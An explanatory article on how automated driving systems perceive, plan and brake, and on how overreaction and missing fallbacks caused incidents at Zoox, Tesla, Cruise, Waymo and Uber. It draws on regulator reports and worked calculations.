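# Overreaction and missing fallback behaviour in automated driving systems

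## How an automated vehicle decides, and what it does when it cannot

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle. It steers, brakes, accelerates, and detects and responds to other road users, within conditions that its developer sets in advance. The term comes from *J3016* (2021), a standard vocabulary for driving automation published by the engineering association SAE International. Driverless taxis have an ADS, but a car whose only automation is emergency braking does not, because the system acts for a moment and a person does the rest of the driving.

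An automated driving system (ADS) can cause harm by overreacting, which means braking or steering much harder than the situation requires. It can also cause harm if it has no safe fallback when normal driving cannot continue. Between 2018 and 2026, vehicles from Uber, Tesla, TuSimple, Cruise, Zoox, Waymo and Baidu had problems of these kinds on public roads.

### From the sensor to the brakes

Suppose a car is following a van at 40 mph, about 18 metres per second. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene many times a second. The lidar on the test vehicle in He and Shi (2025), *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, produces ten scans a second, each with about 115,000 points. Perception software turns the sensor readings into a list of objects, in which the van is an entry with a class, a position and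 a velocity.

A single camera image does not show how fast or in which direction a van is moving. Tracking software has to match the van in the newest image to the same van in earlier ones and calculate how far it has moved. This is part of state estimation, which uses sensor data to estimate the positions and motion of the vehicle and the objects around it.

In the classical design described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the prediction stage then forecasts the tracked van's path over several seconds, and the planning stage uses that forecast to compute a trajectory for the car. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) adds that the planner needs a map and the car's own location, and that it usually works in three layers, which choose a path to the destination, a behaviour such as following or overtaking, and the detailed motion. The control stage converts the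 trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. As the car moves, the sensors record a slightly different scene and the loop starts again. Newer "end-to-end" systems train these stages jointly, which lets more information flow between them but makes it harder for engineers to trace a fault to one module.

Errors pass down this chain with the data. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models the output of perception as W + ε, where W is the real environment and ε is the error, and concentrates on errors that take the form of sudden jumps, random noise or a steady bias. The later stages receive only the sum, so unless perception also passes on a measure of its uncertainty, a planner cannot directly tell whether a van has moved or only its estimated position has changed. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion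 Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two pipelines that passed on different amounts of this uncertainty, and the one that used it handled complex simulated traffic better. This remedy depends on accurate uncertainty estimates, however, and a planner may perform badly if they are too low.

Delay accumulates in the same way. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines end-to-end latency as the total delay from sensor input to actuator output, including the time data spends in transit between programs. Transit can account for most of the delay. On a vehicle running open-source driving software, He and Shi measured an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision, of which messages between modules took 369. At 40 mph, a car travels more than nine metres in 522 milliseconds. A faster messaging method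 cut the average to 290 milliseconds, which by their calculation shortens an emergency stop by about four metres.

### What one metre of error can do

Suppose the van is 20 metres ahead and travelling at the same speed as the car, so the gap is constant. One reading puts the van at 20 metres. The next, a tenth of a second later, puts it at 19 because the software has measured the distance to a different part of the van's rear. A change of one metre in a tenth of a second implies a closing speed of 10 metres per second.

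The effect on the brakes depends on the rule that links them to the estimate. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, give such a rule in full for a simulated driving competition. With d as the gap in metres and c as the closing speed, it first computes the distance available for braking:

g = d − 2.5 − 0.4c

The 2.5 metres are the space to leave at the end, and the 0.4 seconds allow for delay. The deceleration needed to shed the closing speed within that distance is:

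a = c² / 2g

If a exceeds 3 metres per second squared, the car brakes at 1.2 times a, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 8. The false reading gives g = 12.5 and a = 4, so the car would brake at 4.8 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of free fall, although the van ahead has done nothing to require it. Because a depends on the square of c, doubling the error in speed would more than quadruple a.

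The system in the competition avoids this by filtering. It fits a straight line through the gaps measured over the past second and takes the closing speed from the slope. A one-metre error in the last measurement then changes the estimated closing speed by about half a metre per second, and the braking demand stays close to zero.

The filter delays the estimate of closing speed. It needs at least six readings at ten per second, so a newly detected obstacle has no closing speed for the first half second, or nine metres of travel at 40 mph. If the van brakes steadily, the fitted line gives roughly the closing speed of half a second ago. The software also discards the history whenever the gap jumps by more than four metres or a detection goes missing, which restarts the wait. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that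 when a lead vehicle vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller made a similar reset, treating the vehicle as a new object on its return, and started to brake 0.6 seconds late on average.

The response also depends on two other settings, the gain and the trigger threshold. The gain is the size of the response for a given measured change, such as the factor of 1.2 above. The trigger threshold is the level at which the system starts to respond. A high gain or a low threshold makes the system respond quickly and firmly to real hazards, but equally so to errors. A real change and a false one can look identical at the first odd reading. Telling them apart requires more readings, which take time, or evidence from another sensor.

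Designers who add another sensor still have to choose a threshold. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tests a design in which the camera image must confirm each obstacle the radar detects. At the low threshold chosen for use, the system confirmed 99.4 per cent of real obstacles. In evening light, however, street lamps and reflective surfaces produced so many extra image edges that only 27 per cent of its confirmations were correct. Beyond a certain point, raising the threshold made the system reject real obstacles faster than false ones.

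By contrast, the system in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) brakes only after detecting danger signs in several consecutive scans. In trials with traffic crossing the car's path, it braked needlessly in only 1.1 per cent of the harmless cases, but it failed to brake in about a quarter of the collisions that braking could have avoided (8,387 of 34,663). That may be acceptable in its intended role as a last-resort brake, behind a main system that should already have dealt with most crossing traffic, but it would be a poor result for a car's only defence.

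Needless braking also harms people, mainly those in the vehicle behind. When Hiratsuka and colleagues added their emergency brake to a learned driving model, the average number of simulated scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11 out of 150. But in the first set of runs, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. The simulator does not count these collisions as the car's fault, though the team calls abrupt braking a hazard in real traffic. They tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so the benefit may be smaller in other scenes.

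### Inputs unlike the training data

Filtering works on errors that come and go, but does little when the software misreads an object the same way in every frame. Learned models are prone to such consistent errors when the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the situations and sensor readings on which developers trained or tested the system.

This differs from being outside the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an ADS is meant to drive. SAE International's standard gives the example of a truck restricted to daytime trips between a seaport and a distribution centre 30 miles away. Developers define the ODD in writing, but a model's competence depends on what it has learned, so the two may not match. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025)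 gives the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the car's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model can also miss a particular sign because its training settings were chosen for the best overall score.

Conditions can also drift from those in the training data. When a model trained on daytime images is used at night, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in the dark, but the brightness and contrast that the model learned to use have changed. Blurred cameras, loose sensor mountings and heavier rain than the designers expected have the same effect.

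A learned model can be wrong about an unfamiliar input and still assign high confidence to its answer, partly because of how that confidence is calculated. A typical classifier computes a raw score for every label it knows and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The usual conversion, softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose an unfamiliar sign has a red rim like the speed-limit signs in the training set, and its raw scores are 8 for "speed limit", 2 for "no entry" and 1 for "stop". Softmax then gives "speed limit" a probability of 99.7 per cent. This figure compares the known labels with one another without separately measuring how familiar the image is, and there may be no label for "none of these". Training pushes the scores towards correct answers on the training images but leaves them largely unconstrained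 on images unlike those. Separate methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs exist, but they also have limits.

### Who takes over

Fallback is what the system or a person does when normal automated driving cannot continue. In SAE International's scheme, fallback is needed when a failure stops the system from driving reliably or when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD). Who has to act depends on the level of automation. The levels describe the roles that the designers assigned, not how well anyone performs them.

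At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road, supervises the system and takes over at once when necessary. A Level 2 system is therefore driver support, not an ADS. At Level 3 the ADS does all the driving within its ODD, and the person in the seat may stop watching but must remain ready to respond. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. At Level 4 the ADS performs the fallback itself. Božović (2026) gives Waymo's cars as a current example in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*. A September 2026 revision of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate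 risk".

A Level 3 car may sometimes manage the fallback alone, but that does not make it Level 4, which requires the capability wherever the system is meant to drive. As an interview in the magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) explains, the car might pull onto the shoulder after a failure, but the failure could happen on a bridge without shoulders.

A driverless car cannot rely on someone inside to take over. It may be empty, and anyone in it is a passenger who has not been following the traffic and who may be asleep, unable to drive or without a steering wheel. Even a prepared Level 3 user gets several seconds to take over, and the car has to act by itself during that time. At 40 mph, it travels about 90 metres in five seconds.

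### Stopping, and asking for help

An automated fallback is usually meant to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state to which the ADS brings the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. The manoeuvre used to reach it, such as stopping in lane or pulling over, is called the minimal risk manoeuvre, and legislation sets separate conditions for it. Under SAE International's definition, the vehicle may stop in its current path, leave the active lanes or return to its depot, depending on the failure and the surroundings.

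In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out that even after a "minimal risk" manoeuvre, a stopped vehicle can pose more risk than society accepts. They argue that a stop carried out without any analysis of the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven vehicle that lost its connection and braked in a straight line on an urban road with traffic behind it. They varied the braking force and the following drivers' reaction times, and judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions.

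Many driverless vehicles can also call on remote assistance, which is advice or confirmation from a person elsewhere while the ADS keeps control of the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person brakes and steers in real time.

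Neither arrangement can replace an onboard fallback, because the radio link may fail. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and continues under remote guidance. If the connection degrades halfway through, the operator can no longer control the car properly, and the ADS is somewhere its designers never intended it to drive. The car might hit a worker, or brake at full force and cause a rear-end crash. They propose letting a vehicle use remote operation only where it can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the link.

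A fallback also has to be triggered, and the standard leaves the ADS to determine when a temporary change, such as bad weather or hidden lane markings, requires one. If the ADS misclassifies an unfamiliar scene inside its ODD with high confidence, it may detect neither a failure nor an exit from its ODD, and keep driving without starting a fallback.

### Three different failures

Accident reports often describe all these failures as the software "failing to respond correctly", which hides differences that affect how to fix them. In an overreaction, an error passes through the decision chain and produces a response out of proportion to the real situation. Better estimates, more filtering or a higher threshold can prevent this.

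A late or missing reaction has other causes, and those same measures can make it worse. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025), which studies a brake that also uses radio messages between vehicles, lists several causes. The other vehicle may be hidden from view, or it may turn shortly before the crash and make the prediction wrong. The brake may also be designed to wait because the driver could still steer clear.

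An automated driving system can correctly recognise that it should not carry on as before and still choose the wrong fallback. It may stop where other traffic cannot get past, or pull over when it should have stayed still. To avoid this, the system needs information about the vehicle's surroundings and more than one way of coming to a stop, neither of which brake tuning provides.

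## Zoox: braking hard when it was not needed

Within five days in April 2024, two motorcyclists ran into the back of test cars belonging to Zoox, a driverless-taxi company owned by Amazon. Each car had just braked much harder than it needed to. Zoox's ADS was driving the cars, both Toyota Highlanders, with a safety driver at the wheel. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), the NHTSA document that opened it, reports that both collisions happened in daylight and inside the system's ODD. Both caused minor injuries.

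### From two collisions to a recall

The first collision happened in Las Vegas on 24 April. In a chronology filed with the regulator, Zoox wrote that its software "braked unnecessarily hard for an adjacent bicyclist". A motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake, and hit the car. Shepardson and Sophia report for Reuters that the fault occurred when a traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Anyone behind would then expect the car to pull away.

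The second incident happened in San Francisco on 28 April. A motorcyclist who was lane-splitting (riding between lines of slower vehicles) came up fast behind the Zoox car and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car from behind.

The two errors arose in different parts of the decision chain. In Las Vegas the cyclist was real, but the system gave too much weight to the chance that the cyclist would get in the way. In San Francisco the system wrongly predicted the motorcycle's path. Braking was also a doubtful remedy there, because it can help if a motorcycle is about to cut in ahead but makes contact more likely while it is still behind.

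Zoox took interim measures the day after each collision, and NHTSA opened its investigation, PE24015, on 10 May. Investigators asked for data on every hard stop the ADS had commanded, defining "hard" by limits such as the rate of deceleration. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that Zoox vehicles "contributed to" four collisions, three of which involved injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. The federal crash-reporting order did not cover one of the four, so crash reports alone would not have revealed it.

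In March 2025 Zoox filed recall 25E-019. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) lists 258 affected systems, all running software released before 5 November 2024. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and doesn't necessarily require vehicles to return to a workshop. Zoox had already installed the corrected software on its test cars in July 2024 and on its driverless taxis by 7 November 2024.

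Zoox did not think it had a defect to report. It told the regulator that neither fault posed an unreasonable risk, because the situations were unlikely and the consequences mild. It added that neither fault had recurred after 28 April or ever occurred on its driverless taxis. It filed anyway, "in light of NHTSA's position and in the interest of promoting transparency".

The lack of recurrences is weak evidence about the risk from the original software. Zoox had interim measures in place from the day after each collision until the new software arrived, so the clean record mostly reflects those measures and the repair. The mild consequences are also weak evidence, since the harm from a needless stop depends heavily on who is behind the car, how close they are and how fast they are going.

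### What the vehicle behind needs

Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), 10 metres apart. The leader brakes. The follower reacts one second later and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. To stop without touching the leader, the follower needs a starting gap of at least:

gap = vt + v²/2f − v²/2b

Here v is the speed of both vehicles, t is the follower's reaction time, f is the follower's deceleration and b is the leader's. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the leader covers.

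If the leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 14 metres. The follower travels 15 metres while reacting and 16 while braking, or 31 in total. It therefore needs a gap of about 17 metres but has only 10, so it hits the leader about 1.7 seconds after the leader starts to brake, at a closing speed of nearly 9 metres per second (about 20 mph).

If the leader brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it takes 37.5 metres to stop, which is more than the follower's 31. The formula compares only the final positions, but the vehicles do not touch on the way either. The gap shrinks by at most 2.6 metres before the follower, which brakes harder, slows to the leader's speed. With these figures, the follower avoids a collision as long as the leader brakes at no more than about 5.3 metres per second squared.

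The result depends heavily on the follower's behaviour. To avoid a collision in the harder stop from 10 metres back, the follower would have to react in about half a second. A two-second gap, which is 30 metres at this speed, leaves more than enough room. But a follower travelling at 20 metres per second behind a leader travelling at 15 would need about 35 metres. The Las Vegas motorcyclist, who was accelerating, and the San Francisco rider, who was approaching fast, were both in this worse position.

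### Ten false alarms for one emergency

Most of a system's hard stops can be unnecessary even if it brakes hard only when it detects danger. Suppose an ADS meets one real emergency every 100,000 kilometres and falsely detects danger ten times over the same distance. Ten of its eleven hard stops are then unnecessary.

These numbers are illustrative, but the effect is general because emergencies are rare. At an average of 30 kilometres per hour, driving 100,000 kilometres takes about 3,300 hours, during which a system that reassesses the road ten times a second makes about 120 million assessments. Ten false triggers would then be one error in 12 million assessments, an excellent rate for almost any classifier. To reduce unnecessary stops to half of the total, the developers would have to lower the error rate to one in 120 million.

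Another San Francisco collision, which Zoox reported to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, was the one real emergency. An empty Zoox car had almost crossed a junction on a green light when a cyclist on an electric bike veered left into its path and accelerated towards its front. The car braked hard, which Zoox considered appropriate, but could not avoid contact. This stop might look much like the one in Las Vegas in a log of decelerations.

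Raising the trigger threshold reduces false alarms but can also make the system miss real emergencies. Over a million kilometres, the system in the example meets ten emergencies and triggers falsely a hundred times. Suppose a higher threshold removes ninety of the false triggers but also makes the system miss one emergency, so that it fails to brake when someone is in the way. It now makes nineteen hard stops, ten of them unnecessary, and it may brake later in the other nine. The higher threshold is an improvement only if the ninety needless stops would have done more harm than the missed emergency and any later braking.

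Another option is to wait for more evidence before braking hard, as Uber did when it added a delay to prevent false alarms. At 15 metres per second, waiting half a second adds 7.5 metres to the stopping distance in a real emergency. Braking gently at 3 metres per second squared during that half second, and then at 8, adds only about 4.5 metres. It also shows the car's brake lights to the driver behind from the start. If the alarm turns out to be false, the car has lost about 3 mph. This graded response reduces the harm from acting on a wrong estimate, though it does not make the estimate more accurate.

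### The smoke event of June 2026

A second Zoox recall also involved hard braking, but had a different cause. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox taxi came to a fire scene that had no cones around it and was hidden by heavy smoke. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the taxi entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it as it reversed, and first responders then placed cones across two of the three through lanes. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar event in its records.

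The recall describes the defect as a failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. On that account, the car braked hard because it recognised the hazard late, although the braking by itself resembles the overreactions of 2024. Halving the distance left for braking doubles the deceleration needed. A car travelling at 15 metres per second can stop by decelerating at 2.8 metres per second squared if it recognises an obstruction 40 metres away, but it needs 7.5 if it recognises the obstruction at 15 metres.

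Late recognition is therefore the better description, although Zoox gave no speed, distance or deceleration for the event, so a gentler stop might still have been enough. The distinction matters for the repair because a higher braking threshold might have prevented the needless stop in Las Vegas, but in the smoke it would probably have let the car drive further into the fire scene. The car in the smoke also needed a better response than stopping where it was, since it had to back out afterwards.

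The recall covered 105 vehicles. Zoox first strengthened its operational measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released software with improved smoke detection on 15 July.

### The inquiries into Tesla and Cruise

Zoox's fleet is too small to show how common unnecessary braking is. NHTSA has investigated the problem in two larger groups of vehicles, with different outcomes.

The Tesla inquiry concerned cars with driver assistance, whose drivers remained responsible for driving. When NHTSA opened it in February 2022, the agency had 354 complaints of "phantom braking" and estimated that the inquiry covered 416,000 cars. By the time it closed, those numbers had grown to 25,900 reported incidents and 695,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The complaints were about cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. NHTSA distinguished these from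 automatic emergency braking, which was the subject of a separate Tesla recall in 2021.

Drivers typically said that the car lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many described sunny days with shadows on the road. Some of the data fitted the timing of Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla issued software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. But complaint numbers are an imperfect measure of frequency, because they also rose with recalls and press coverage.

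NHTSA identified no collisions. It closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action, citing a "low demonstrated hazard", but said this was not a finding that no defect exists. The following-distance example suggests why so many incidents could happen without a crash. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means decelerating at about 3.4 metres per second squared, close to the milder case. Drivers also typically ended the braking themselves by pressing the accelerator. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so Tesla's record is weak evidence that unneeded braking is safe in driverless taxis.

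From December 2022 to August 2024, NHTSA investigated the driverless fleet of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, and examined 7,632 hard-braking events. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports that Cruise vehicles contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. Cruise recalled the software on its whole US fleet of 1,194 vehicles. It named three possible causes: a wrong prediction of the path of someone following closely, less precise sensing at such short range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. The first closely resembles Zoox's error in San Francisco. According to The Washington Times (2024), Cruise, too, disagreed that a recall was necessary, but agreed to it to end the investigation.

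Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about one in 760. At that rate, the ninety false stops removed by a higher threshold in the earlier example would have caused about 0.12 crashes. Developers would then be accepting eight or nine missed emergencies for each rear-end crash they prevented, which looks like a poor trade. The true ratio may be lower, because NHTSA counted the events without judging whether the braking was appropriate, and the crash rate for needless stops alone could be higher. Even so, the calculation helps explain why developers tolerate many false alarms, and why they have more to gain from better predictions and softer first responses than from a higher threshold.

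### Who runs into whom

The best recent data do not show that other drivers run into Waymo's vehicles unusually often, as we would expect if the vehicles often braked without reason. Waymo has the most driverless miles in these studies.

*Rise of the machines* (2026), by Eric Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. It found that Waymo's rate of rear-ending another vehicle was 91 per cent lower, and its rate of being rear-ended was 40 per cent lower. Carrier Management (2026) gives the sample as 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles, which is small for such a detailed breakdown.

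An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found more mixed results. ScienceBlog reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles significantly less often than human drivers did, but in Phoenix other vehicles rear-ended them slightly more often.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used another method, which covers every operator and needs no mileage figures. Jang compared how often automated vehicles struck another vehicle with how often they were struck, in rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Among human drivers the two counts are equal, so the ratio of striking to struck is 1. For driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024 it was 0.121 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about 12 crashes as the striking vehicle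 for every 100 as the struck one.

A ratio this low could mean that automated vehicles rarely hit anyone, or that other drivers hit them unusually often because they brake abruptly. Jang acknowledges the second possibility but finds no sign of it, since 52 per cent of automated vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact, against 65 per cent of human-driven ones. This is a weak test of abrupt braking, because a car struck while braking hard may still be moving.

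The insurance institute's rates are more helpful here. If Waymo's striking rate is 9 per cent of the human rate and its struck rate is 60 per cent, the ratio between them is 0.15, close to Jang's figure. The ratio is low because Waymo's cars rarely hit others, and others also hit them less often than they hit human-driven cars. The two studies do not confirm each other independently, because they draw on many of the same crash reports. A lower struck rate also does not prove that Waymo's cars never braked needlessly, because smoother cars might have been struck even less often.

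*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) sorted automated-vehicle crashes by what was happening just before impact, which gives some idea of how many braking could account for. In 33 per cent, one vehicle ran into another that had stopped, and in 11 per cent, into one that was slowing down. Needless braking would appear mainly in the second group, but the first could also include cars that had braked to a halt for no reason, along with those waiting at red lights.

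None of these counts shows who was at fault. In both April 2024 crashes, a motorcyclist hit a Zoox car from behind after riding in a way that left little margin for error. But Zoox accepted that its cars had braked unnecessarily hard, and NHTSA concluded that they had contributed to the crashes. Both vehicles can help cause a rear-end crash, and statistics that record only the striking vehicle omit the lead vehicle's contribution.

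The crash narratives are also biased, because the operators write them. Jang used a language model to classify the narratives and checked the results against the recorded points of contact. The contact data showed the automated vehicle as the striking party in 26 crashes, but the model's classification, based on the operators' text, matched in only 7 of them. Jang therefore based the ratio on the contact data.

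### The federal tests for false braking

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, limits needless braking by these systems on new light vehicles. In either of two track tests, the system must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared) of deceleration beyond what the driver's own braking would produce. In the following-distance example, a lead vehicle braking at that rate would reduce the gap by less than two metres.

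Both tests take place at 80 kilometres per hour (50 mph) in daylight, on a dry road and without fog or smoke. The car does each test once with the driver braking and once without. In one test, it drives over a steel plate used to cover holes in roadworks, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, it passes between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart. Neither test includes a cyclist beside the car or a motorcycle coming up behind, so a system with Zoox's 2024 faults could pass both.

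In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA concedes that the two tests are not comprehensive. It was replying to carmakers who objected to a different requirement, that cars avoid all contact with a pedestrian dummy, or with a test vehicle at speeds up to 100 kilometres per hour. They argued that to meet it, cars would have to brake earlier and on less evidence, which would produce more false alarms. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, presented a simulation of a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction, in which the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than a human driver behind it could react.

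NHTSA called these objections largely speculative because the carmakers had no data showing that false alarms would increase, though the agency had no data to rule out an increase. It assumed that the rate would stay the same, and reasoned that some extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to make the standard's costs exceed its benefits, which it estimated at 17 to 21 times the costs. For false alarms that the tests miss, the agency relies on investigations and recalls, which can take account of the circumstances of each case. The Alliance considered this unfair to manufacturers, who might have to recall cars for a side effect of meeting the standard.

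The recalls at Zoox and Cruise show that this backstop can work, at least for small fleets that the operator owns and can update within days. But it works only after people have been hit, and it can be slow. The Tesla inquiry took more than four years.

The standard applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, or a year later for small manufacturers. The Alliance challenged it in court in January 2025, but the case has been on hold since February of that year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed delaying both dates by two years. The title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision, but the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the proposal.

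NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Tests had shown that cars from the 2025 model year still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from a safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, that called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The agency is also asking for data on false-positive braking, which neither side could produce in 2024.

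## Uber in Tempe: a delay added to prevent false alarms

Uber's one-second delay before hard braking was in use on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 SUV to which Uber had added its own experimental ADS. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's recorded data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a dry road with street lighting at 9:58 p.m. Herzberg was crossing from the left, pushing a bicycle, at a place with no crosswalk. The SUV was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit.

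The SUV's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. The sensors kept detecting her until the crash, and the automated driving system reported no faults. The SUV still hit her at 39 mph, having slowed mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

### How the software lost her direction of travel

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the positions where the sensors had already detected it and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. An unknown object, classed as "other", got no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old class.

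Herzberg's class changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
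| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

By 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar had been detecting her for a second. When the software changed her class from "other" to "vehicle", it excluded that second of movement from its calculation. This left only a single position, so it predicted that she would not move. At 3.9 seconds it had a short history under the new class, but it combined this with a vehicle's usual goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the SUV. Then the class changed again and the process restarted.

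Her real movement was much simpler. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central reservation. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, about 6 metres from that kerb, judging by the road's dimensions. She had covered about 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, a brisk walking pace of about 1.8 metres per second. A straight line through those two positions puts her in the SUV's lane when the SUV arrived. At 3.9 seconds the SUV was still 74 metres away, and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the gentler rate in the Zoox following-distance example, would have stopped it in 67 metres.

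This rough calculation uses positions worked out after the crash, and a live system would have had noisier data. Still, it suggests that the sensors had collected enough information to predict a conflict nearly four seconds ahead.

The assumption that unknown objects stay still caused another error at 1.5 seconds, when Herzberg was partly in the SUV's lane. The software planned to steer around her on the right, but she was walking to the right, into the SUV's planned path. Within 0.3 seconds the plan was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency for the first time.

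Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, suspected a fault of this kind before the NTSB published its technical findings. He suggested in *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver* that the software might not have recognised that the unknown object, the car and the bicycle were the same object.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Doing so might have helped, because the software could use a person's observed speed to predict a crossing as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes the missed classification to the lack of a crosswalk, since the design made no allowance for people crossing elsewhere. Yet Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians, and its training course prepared operators for them.

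### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as one in which avoiding a collision would require braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, or require braking to increase faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the system detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the system was supposed to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when this delay began.

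Uber first said that it had disabled emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the preliminary accident report quoted in Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018). It later told investigators, more specifically, that it feared false alarms, which could make the vehicle carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

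The fear had some basis. False alarms can easily outnumber real emergencies, as the Zoox example showed. Other vehicles had already rear-ended Uber's test vehicles 25 times in 18 months of automated driving, though the NTSB does not say how many of those crashes followed hard braking.

If the danger remained after one second and braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the collision, the vehicle braked as hard as those limits allowed. If braking within those limits could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gently. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The NTSB records no separate reason for this rule, but it fits Uber's general approach of relying mainly on the operator in emergencies.

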